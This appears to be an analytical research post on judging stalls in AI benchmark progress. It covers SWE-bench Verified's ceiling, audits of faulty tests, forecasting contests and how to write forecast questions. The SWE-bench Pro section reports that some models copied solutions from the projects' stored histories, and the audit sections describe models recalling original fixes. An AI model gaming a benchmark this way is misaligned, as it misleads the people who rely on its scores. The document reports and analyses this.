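| 2024 | GPT-4o | 23% or 33.2%, depending on the scaffold |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom scaffold |
| Aug 2025 | Best model at the time | 74.9% |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
| By Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95% |

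The record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in about three months and then stopped, though OpenAI described the rise as six months of slower progress. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 0.3 points of the record, a difference of one or two problems. Sampling error on 500 problems is much larger than that, so nobody could tell the three models apart from these scores. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the benchmark was saturated if its ceiling was just above 81% and stagnating if the ceiling was much higher.

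Changes in the test protocol make the curve harder to read. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, where the group publishes its own test results, records a major upgrade to its scaffold, software environments and token limits on 12 February 2026. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI retested the same models. A chart mixing old and new results would therefore show a jump in the middle of the flat months, even though no new model had caused it.

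Testers also leave out different problems. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. These omissions probably affect scores much less than the scaffold does. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 problems would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

### OpenAI's audit

To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems, or about 82:

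| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand details that a correct repair does not need | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description doesn't include that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmer fixed three faults at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

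The figure of 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, and faulty tests are one cause of such trouble. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. Tests that are too lenient may be more common among the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit, since they let a model pass without a proper repair.

#### Models that remembered the repairs

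OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5 had access to the original fix, so another model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much.

Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new line of code from the fix for a Django problem when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that a fix added when given an ID and part of a description.

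The published example for Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model quoted several lines from Astropy, an astronomy library, including a comment. But the original repair deleted those lines, and the question described what the repair was meant to stop. Opus 4.5 could have answered by remembering the old code without having seen the repair.

All three models had evidently seen some of the material, but OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 repairs each could recall, so these examples do not show how much contamination raised the scores. As with MMLU, removing every copy of the test from the training data would not eliminate contamination, because projects such as Django include the repairs in their current code.

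### Was the limit 84%?

If no model could pass any of the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Opus 4.5 would then have been less than three points from the limit, which would be enough to explain the months of flat scores.

But a model can sometimes pass a faulty test honestly. It might choose the expected function name because the project names similar functions in the same way, or notice a related fault and repair that too. If a faultless model passes a share q of the faulty problems, the effective ceiling in per cent is

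83.6 + 16.4q

The way OpenAI chose the problems suggests that q is above zero. It audited problems that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 attempts, so o3 may have solved some of the 82 faulty ones at least once. OpenAI also called the faulty problems "extremely difficult or impossible", which leaves open that some can be solved.

GPT-5.2 then solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, at least 449 problems are passable, and the limit is at least 89.8%. OpenAI took these successes as a sign of contamination. On one Django problem, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning stated that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An engineer who knew Django well might have remembered the same thing, so it isn't clear whether this counts as leaked information or useful knowledge.

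Epoch AI had published a higher estimate of the ceiling eight months before the audit. Brand and Denain found 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the test. Allowing for faults in problems that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They estimated an overall error rate of 5% to 10%, which implies a ceiling of 90% to 95% if no system can pass an invalid problem.

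By their count, at least one of the five systems had already solved each of the other 415 problems, or 83% of the test. Brand and Denain judged 26 of the 40 unsolved problems they checked to be sound. That is hard to reconcile with an honest limit of 84%, which would mean that the systems of mid-2025 had together solved almost every solvable problem.

#### What scores above 84% mean

Later models passed the supposed limit easily. The table gives the smallest number of faulty problems each must have passed, assuming that it solved all 418 of the others:

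| Model | Score | Faulty problems passed, at least | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 52 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 57 | 70% |

So models could pass most of the problems that OpenAI's reviewers had judged faulty. Either the reviewers were too strict, or the models were good at working out what the tests required, or they had memorized the fixes.

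Anthropic tried to detect whether Mythos Preview had copied the original repairs. A Claude model compared each repair with the original and estimated the probability of copying, while a simpler program looked for copied comments. If either check flagged an attempt by any model in the comparison, Anthropic removed that problem for all of them. At its main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three versions of SWE-bench and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

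Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified before the filter, so at least 9.6 points of that lead remained after it. This means Mythos Preview solved over 40 more problems than Opus 4.6 without obvious copying. Opus 4.6 therefore probably had about ten points of real room to improve when it scored 80.8%.

Anthropic was assessing its own model, and the filter has an important gap. If a model remembers only the name of a required function and writes the rest itself, its repair may look original. Anthropic also found signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder problems. When Anthropic put the flagged problems back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same.

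Other tests make it unlikely that memorization explains most of the gain. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's training data ended, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis, puts the model a month or two ahead of the trend on many good benchmarks. Mythos Preview's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified may still overstate how often it could repair code it had never seen.

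### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says they cover four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified covers one. Within a day of the recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, in which the most common fault was lenient tests. One task would instead fail a correct solution, because the project's programmers had made "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and the benchmark had kept their original tests.

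OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, which classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the test). Panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

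By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%.

Lenient tests explain part of the contradiction, because OpenAI counts a task as broken if an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. If those tasks are not counted as broken, the supposed limit rises to 75.3% on the engineers' count and 76.7% on the agents'. Fable 5 still scored about four or five percentage points higher, so it must have passed at least 26 tasks whose faults should have made them harder. Since some faults raise scores and others lower them, a ceiling can't be calculated from the 30% figure alone.

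The rise of 57 points is also hard to interpret because scores on SWE-bench Pro depend heavily on the protocol. Morph, a software vendor, lists three different "best" scores: 61.5% on Scale AI's standard public test, 51.5% on its private one, and 89.9% reported by a developer for its own model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history and blocking internet access.

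Developers have since turned to newer tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reported that the model more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on one of them, Frontier-Bench. If the record on SWE-bench Verified now stays near 95%, that will be weak evidence that models have stopped improving.

### What an observer could have concluded in January 2026

In January 2026, the SWE-bench Verified record of 80.9% was about two months old. The top score had risen six points since August, and the next major models had not come out. Two months without a new record was too short a period to be evidence of a stall in coding ability.

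Brand and Denain gave the best public estimate of the ceiling, 90% to 95%, which left nine to 14 points of headroom above a score of 80.9%. They had also judged most of the unsolved problems in their sample to be sound, so better models could still improve on that score. CodeSOTA called the test "far from saturated" at 80.9% and expected it to remain useful for another one or two years. CodeSOTA was right about the headroom but too optimistic about the time, since a model reached 93.9% within five months.

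Other measures also suggested that models were improving. On METR's tasks, for example, Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon than GPT-5, although the estimates were rough. It was reasonable to conclude that models were still getting better at programming, but that SWE-bench Verified could not measure how quickly.

The observer should have been more doubtful about the ability that 80.9% seemed to represent. Brand and Denain had already warned that the risk of contamination was high and that a repair could pass the tests while introducing new faults. Stronger evidence came in March, when METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review repairs that had passed. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many of them.

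By late February, the case for a ceiling looked much stronger than in January, because three models had scored almost the same and OpenAI's audit seemed to put the limit just above them. Someone who took the 84% at face value would have expected almost no further gains. A commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview* thought the test topped out well below 100% and wasn't sure 93.9% was possible.

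Results for each problem would have been more useful than the total scores or the number of faulty tests. Opus 4.5 failed about 95 problems. With per-problem results, an observer could have checked how many of those another model had solved, and whether it wrote a sound fix or reproduced the original fix.

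## How forecasts of benchmark scores have fared

Since 2021, forecasters have predicted the best scores on MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and several other benchmarks. Their record matters for judging stalls because forecasters who regularly underestimate progress will also overestimate the chance of a stall. In the first contests, they underestimated progress. By 2025 they erred in both directions, and whether a forecast was too high or too low sometimes depended on a rule about which results counted.

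### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH test, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first round with the results:

| Benchmark | Skill | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
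|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | General and professional knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters gave both a single estimate and a probability distribution for each score. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If such ranges are well calibrated, about one result in ten should fall outside them, but here two out of four did.

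The forecast of 12.7% for MATH was too low because Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day of the deadline. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, puts the previous record at 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. The prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had published his own predictions, thought 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no limit on the distribution. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

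A commenter on Steinhardt's review suggested that forecasters should have allowed for a jump in scores because few people had tried the test. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A low score after a few attempts is weak evidence of what existing methods can do, as GPT-4o's results on ARC-AGI-1 later showed.

The forecasters expected progress on MATH to continue at a roughly steady pace in log-odds. Starting from a record of 6.9%, they predicted 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, which are log-odds gains of about 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The actual gain by June 2022 was 2.6, so they underestimated how fast models would improve.

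#### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU. He compared them with forecasts on Hypermind and on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had.

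Hypermind's forecasters predicted the MATH result well, but the MMLU result was far outside their predicted range. In July 2022, their median MMLU forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt objected at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give 74.2%.

This is the clearest case of a crowd expecting a slowdown. The MMLU record had risen about 19 points in the previous year, and the forecast implied a gain of five. Measured in log-odds with a ceiling of 97%, the expected pace was less than a third of the earlier one, although the test still had nearly 30 points of headroom. GPT-4 then raised the record by another 19 points. However, the median may not reflect what forecasters believed in 2022. A participant asked whether it included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated, and suspected that Hypermind's display of the current score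 had pulled uninformed forecasts down towards that score.

Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts. On MMLU, he had correctly expected larger models to bring most of the gain. On MATH, he had forgotten that later models would also learn from more data, and that a new model can be worse in some respects than the record-holder. The version of GPT-4 that reached 69.6% had extra training on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

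Forecasts made close to the deadline are much weaker evidence of skill. The final median forecast for the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, almost exactly right, but OpenAI had published GPT-4's score more than three months earlier.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of forecasters in this period was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects of the questions and others "superforecasters", who have strong records on general questions. The organisers asked about benchmark scores in 2024 and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities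 they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows probably show the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one models reached. Steinhardt's figures support this reading, since they imply that the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MMLU in 2024 was about 90%, close to Gemini Ultra's score. Over many independent questions, well-calibrated forecasters would average about 50% on this measure. Both groups therefore underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more.

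Part of the superforecasters' error on MATH came from missing recent news. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, their 95th-percentile forecast for 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50.3%. They raised their forecasts in the second stage. One participant cited the first Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

The same forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. So a general habit of expecting technology to change slowly cannot explain their errors on AI.

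### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better on a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from 421 people with the results. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts.

| Benchmark | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
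|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were about right, two were too low and one was too high. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters reasoned that scores usually rise quickly through the middle of the range and that developers were working hard on this test. The record passed 88% in April 2026, a little over three months after the deadline.

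Many respondents expected developers to withhold high Cybench scores because good results on a hacking test would bring scrutiny. Their low forecasts therefore partly reflected what they thought developers would publish. Flat published scores would have been poor evidence that models had stopped improving on the test.

The survey doesn't show that forecasters in general had learned from their earlier mistakes, since different people took part. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the participants expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such a group is unlikely to underestimate progress by much.

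Some other forecasts for 2025 were clearly too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The actual score was about 75%, as tdko (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of individual forecasts, includes a forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, but none did.

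Metaculus forecasters probably also overestimated progress on Humanity's Last Exam. In the second half of 2025, their median forecast for the best score by the end of the year was 51.9%. Lee puts the record at still only 44.7% in April 2026. But models can score higher with search tools, so the forecast could still have been close if the question allowed them.

In 2026, some forecasts were again too low. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a forecast of METR's time horizons for the whole year, made in mid-January, that looked clearly too conservative by early March.

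The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a round in which panelists forecast how the growing use of AI would affect AI research and the leading technology companies. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round, in which they forecast METR's time horizons. These later forecasts will be hard to score because, as of May 2026, METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

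### Questions about a plateau

Most of these questions asked for a score, but a few asked directly whether progress would stop. An archived page for Metaculus' *Will AI capabilities plateau with the next generation (GPT-5, etc.) of language models?* shows forecasts of 20% for Claude 4 Opus, 18% for Gemini 2 Ultra and 9% for GPT-5. The page doesn't give resolution criteria or an outcome, and neither has turned up elsewhere, so the forecasters' accuracy cannot be judged. Tying the question to product names was also a problem, because Google seems never to have released a model called Gemini 2 Ultra.

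Whether GPT-5 marked a plateau depends on the measure. In Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a *New Scientist* journalist defends the claim that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. He points to MMLU, where GPT-4 gained 42 points over GPT-3 and GPT-5 gained only a few more. But GPT-4 had already scored too high on that test for GPT-5 to gain much more.

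Epoch AI used time horizons instead. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The gap between releases was a few months shorter the second time, so the horizon doubled roughly every six months in both periods. A question about whether progress had plateaued could therefore have resolved Yes if it was based on MMLU but No if it was based on time horizons.

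Users of Manifold, a site where anyone can write a question and people bet on it with play money, have written several questions about slowdowns. The wording causes a different problem in each:

| Question | Rule | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| *Will the highest-scoring LLM on Dec 31, 2026 show <10% improvement over 2025's best average benchmark performance?* (2025) | Yes if the best average on five tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, rises by less than a tenth | The tests have almost no headroom |
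| *Will GPT5 show clear signs of diminishing returns?* | No if the evidence is ambiguous | A real but unclear slowdown counts as No |
| *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall by EOY 2025?* | The author judges the consensus of opinion | Forecasters must predict opinion and the author's reading of it |
| *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* | Yes if the trend is that slow over some stretch of four months or more before 2026 | The original text did not define the calculation |

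Almost any amount of progress would count as a stall under the question about a 10% improvement. If the best average in 2025 is 90%, the 2026 leader must score 99% for the question to resolve No. Faulty questions in MMLU and the other tests probably put that score out of reach. The archived price of 59% for Yes is therefore very weak evidence about whether traders expected models to stop improving.

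On the METR question, a trader had to ask whether the author meant the 50% or the 80% horizon. The author settled on 50% in November 2025, a month before the deadline. But the answer could still depend on METR's choice of tasks. Take the four months after GPT-5's release on 7 August. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the end of them, and METR has measured both models on its original tasks and on the set it introduced in January 2026:

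| Task set | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling time over the four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 137 minutes | 289 minutes | About 3.7 months |
| January 2026 | 214 minutes | 320 minutes | About 6.9 months |

On this calculation, the question would resolve No with the original tasks and Yes with the new ones. The new figures came out after the deadline, but anyone writing a similar question today would have to choose which set of tasks to use.

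### Rules about which scores count

The MMLU question on Hypermind and Metaculus had much more careful wording, which Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* reproduces. Even so, it left gaps:

| Issue | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models specifically trained on MMLU data are not eligible | Outsiders can rarely check this |
| Unreleased models | They count if someone reports the score | Some people can know the answer before the public does |
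| Self-reported scores | A paper or a developer's official announcement is enough | Nobody else has to reproduce the score |
| Protocol | No rule | Gemini Ultra's vote over 32 answers counts |
| Tools | No rule | A model could use a calculator or run code |

One entrant in both the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament had learned GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it, and chose not to forecast MMLU. In the comments on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, another reader argued that such people should take part because their knowledge makes the forecast more accurate. A third replied that trading on confidential information breaks a promise to whoever shared it. Because the rules counted unreleased models, the meaning of the crowd's forecast depended on whether people with inside knowledge took part.

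The missing protocol rule affects how accurate the forecasts for 2024 look. In August 2023, the median Metaculus forecast for MMLU in June 2024 was 90.2%. That was almost exactly right if Gemini Ultra's 90.0% counts, but at least 1.5 points too high if only results from the standard 5-shot protocol count. The superforecasters' MMLU forecast would look better under the 5-shot rule, because the record would be further below their 95th percentile.

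Metaculus forecasters overestimated the June 2023 record on MATH, but only because a rule about training data excluded a higher score. The final median in *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, and the question resolved at 69.6%, just below the middle half of the forecast. The paper behind that result also described a way of choosing among many answers that added about ten points. Steinhardt disqualified the higher score because the method had used training data that the rules did not allow. If it had counted, the record would have been close to 80%, above the forecasters' median.

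Within weeks after that deadline, a dispute arose over whether scores achieved with tools should count. A new paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One commenter on Steinhardt's post found nothing in the Metaculus text that excluded this result. Another, who had helped collect the human scores for MATH, said that the ban on calculators dated from early 2022 and linked to a comment under a different Metaculus question. He argued that a model with code can solve many competition problems by trying every possible answer, so the problems no longer test problem-solving. Others thought the score should include such tools if models will have them in use. Both views are reasonable, but a forecaster who had not found the linked comment could not have known which one applied.

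A forecasting question tied to one test protocol also becomes difficult to settle once developers report scores under other protocols or stop reporting the test. *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance* (Lawrence, 2023) depended on MMLU scores from a prompt with a few worked examples. Metaculus annulled the question in September 2025, but the page gives no reason.

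Members of the standing panel estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress. An answer of 30% for "rapid" should therefore not be read as a 30% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out this error, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A critic also complained that even the "slow" scenario described AI at or near human level on most tasks. A panelist who expected a stall would have had no suitable option.

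### Did forecasters expect slowdowns?

Forecasters can underestimate progress without expecting it to slow. The 2021 forecasts for MATH, for example, assumed a steady pace that was too low. The 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified overestimated progress. Of the three, only the 2022 Hypermind median for MMLU wrongly implied a slowdown, the mistake that would most directly lead someone to overestimate the chance of a stall.

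Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests how forecasters could get into the habit of predicting too little change. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will take 50 years on average to occur, and until it does, people who say 0% will have a better record than people who correctly say 2%. Forecasters who learn from short-term questions may therefore learn to predict no change.

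The tournament results fit part of Sempere's account. Across the 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow trends. The no-change rule would have done very badly on MATH and MMLU. But Sempere's account does not explain why the same forecasters expected too much change in climate technology.

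The evidence of a general bias on AI is also thinner than the number of questions suggests. If the tournament's four AI results were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would see probabilities as low as the superforecasters' less than 1% of the time. They would see ones as low as the experts' about 13% of the time, which is not unusual enough to establish a bias. (Both figures come from Fisher's method, a standard way of combining separate probabilities.)

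But the results were not independent. The forecasters all made their predictions in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the same few developers then improved their models on all four tasks. If the four results count as a single surprise, the superforecasters gave it roughly a one-in-ten chance (9.7% on average). Minerva alone also accounts for Hypermind's MATH error in 2022 and the superforecasters' low first-stage forecasts. The early record is therefore good evidence that forecasters missed the advances of 2022 and 2023, but it only weakly suggests that they would underestimate progress in another period.

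Extrapolating the recent trend may be a better starting point than either expecting a stall or correcting for past pessimism. In the tournament, even the combined median forecast did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six more elaborate forms of extrapolation on past data. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or computing power. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and converted it into a score. None of these methods could have helped much with MATH in August 2021, when the test was a few months old and its record had not yet moved.

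## How to write a question on a stall

Many past disputes over benchmark forecasts came from gaps in the rules. A question about a stall needs more rules than a question about a score, because a flat score can have many causes. The example below uses Tidewater, the invented shipping-law test, which has 500 questions, a record of 61% and an effective ceiling of 95%.

**Will progress on Tidewater stall in 2027?** The answer is No if a new model beats the starting record by at least 26 questions, and Yes if none does, under these rules:

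| Issue | Rule |
|---|---|
| Test and protocol | Models take the 500-question version published on 1 October 2026. Each model answers once, at its highest reasoning setting, without tools or worked examples. |
| Tester | Only results from the Tidewater team's own runs count. |
| Starting point | The starting record is the team's highest published score on 31 December 2026: 305 correct answers, or 61%. There must be at least ten points of headroom. |
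| Minimum gain | A new model must get at least 331 answers right. |
| Window | The team must receive the model during 2027 and publish its score by 31 January 2028. |
| Fresh questions | In October 2027 the team writes 500 new questions of similar difficulty and runs the starting record-holder on them. In January 2028 it runs the best new model. A lead of 26 or more on these questions makes the answer No, and a lead below 13 makes it Yes. Anything in between leaves the original result in place. |
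| Enough new models | The team must test at least four flagship models from three developers, with 90 days or more between the first and last release. A flagship is a main numbered release from a developer with a model in the top ten of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). |
| Corrections | If the team corrects the answer key, it rescores every model and recalculates the headroom and the required gain. |
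| Abandonment | If the team stops testing before the window ends, a Yes becomes void. |
| Withheld models | Unreleased models count if the team has tested them. If a developer announces a stronger general-purpose model and keeps it from the team for 90 days, a Yes becomes void. |

If a question is void, no forecast on it counts. A Yes would also be void if there were too few new models or if a correction left too little headroom.

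### The reasons for the rules

A single tester and a fixed protocol keep the result from depending on the prompt, as it did when Gemini Ultra scored above GPT-4 on MMLU with one prompt and below it with another. The writer should also choose a test that people are likely to keep running. To find one, the writer can use the filter that Akhtar and colleagues applied to benchmarks from developers' reports, which kept only those that appeared in at least five reports.

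The minimum gain has to be large enough to matter and too large to be noise. Tidewater has 34 points of headroom, and 15% of that is 5.1 points. The standard error of a score of 61% on 500 questions is 2.2 points, and the paired error of a difference is about the same size, so chance could produce a gap of up to 4.3 points. The writer takes the larger figure, 5.1 points, and rounds it up to 26 questions. With only 200 questions, chance could produce a gap of up to 6.8 points, so the minimum gain would have to be at least that large.

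A model that is truly five points better would reach the required score about half the time, while one that is eight points better would reach it about 90% of the time. The 15% share of headroom is a matter of judgment, but a share works better than a fixed number of points because three points is less than a tenth of the headroom at a score of 61% and almost a third of it at 85%.

Without the headroom rule, a saturated test would count as a stall. If nobody has audited the test, the writer can read 100 of the record-holder's wrong answers, as Manning did for part-of-speech tagging, and estimate how many are due to errors in the answer key.

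The fresh questions guard against test questions having leaked into the training data of both the new models and the record-holder. The team has to run the record-holder on them before the developer withdraws that model. For example, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic guarantees access to Claude Fable 5.2 only until 9 November 2027.

A flat record isn't evidence of a stall if nobody has tested new models. Requiring tests of at least four flagship models in a year is realistic, since Akhtar and colleagues found that most benchmarks had results for about five to seven recent, highly capable models. The 90-day rule is needed because releases cluster. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin. Results for those models alone would cover only a fortnight of the year.

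"Flagship" is hard to define. For one of its datasets, Epoch AI used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This definition is easy to check but would miss a new competitor. Sempere describes a broader definition, in which a leading lab is one that has trained a model within the last two years using at least a hundredth of the compute of the largest training run at the time. This would include new competitors, but developers may stop publishing the figures needed to apply it. Using the top ten of a public index is a compromise between the two.

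### Models that the public cannot use

A public record can also go flat because developers withhold their best models. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly while Anthropic's Mythos remained unreleased. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as similar to, but slightly worse than, Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores lists an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, so the index could not reflect any progress that model represented.

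The answer can depend on whether unreleased models count. Mythos Preview, which was unreleased, ended the flat stretch on SWE-bench Verified with a score of 93.9%. If only released models had counted, the stretch would have lasted until one of them beat 80.9%. The Tidewater question counts unreleased models because it is about whether models are improving rather than what customers can buy.

Restricting access to a model does not always hide a higher score. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to verified organisations, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so the two would probably get similar scores on shipping law. OpenAI has also limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That restriction would matter for a hacking test but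 not for Tidewater, so only a general-purpose model can void a Yes.

The rule still depends on developers announcing the models they withhold. Regular figures from inside the companies would help. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking progress with its log-perplexity figures. Such a series could include models before their release, although outsiders would have to trust the figures.

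### False alarms

Even if models keep improving at their usual pace, a flat stretch will sometimes occur by chance. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Suppose that new leaders arrive at random with that median wait. The chance of seeing no new leader halves every seven weeks, so after t weeks it is

(1/2)^(t/7)

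This gives about 8% after six months and 0.6% after a year.

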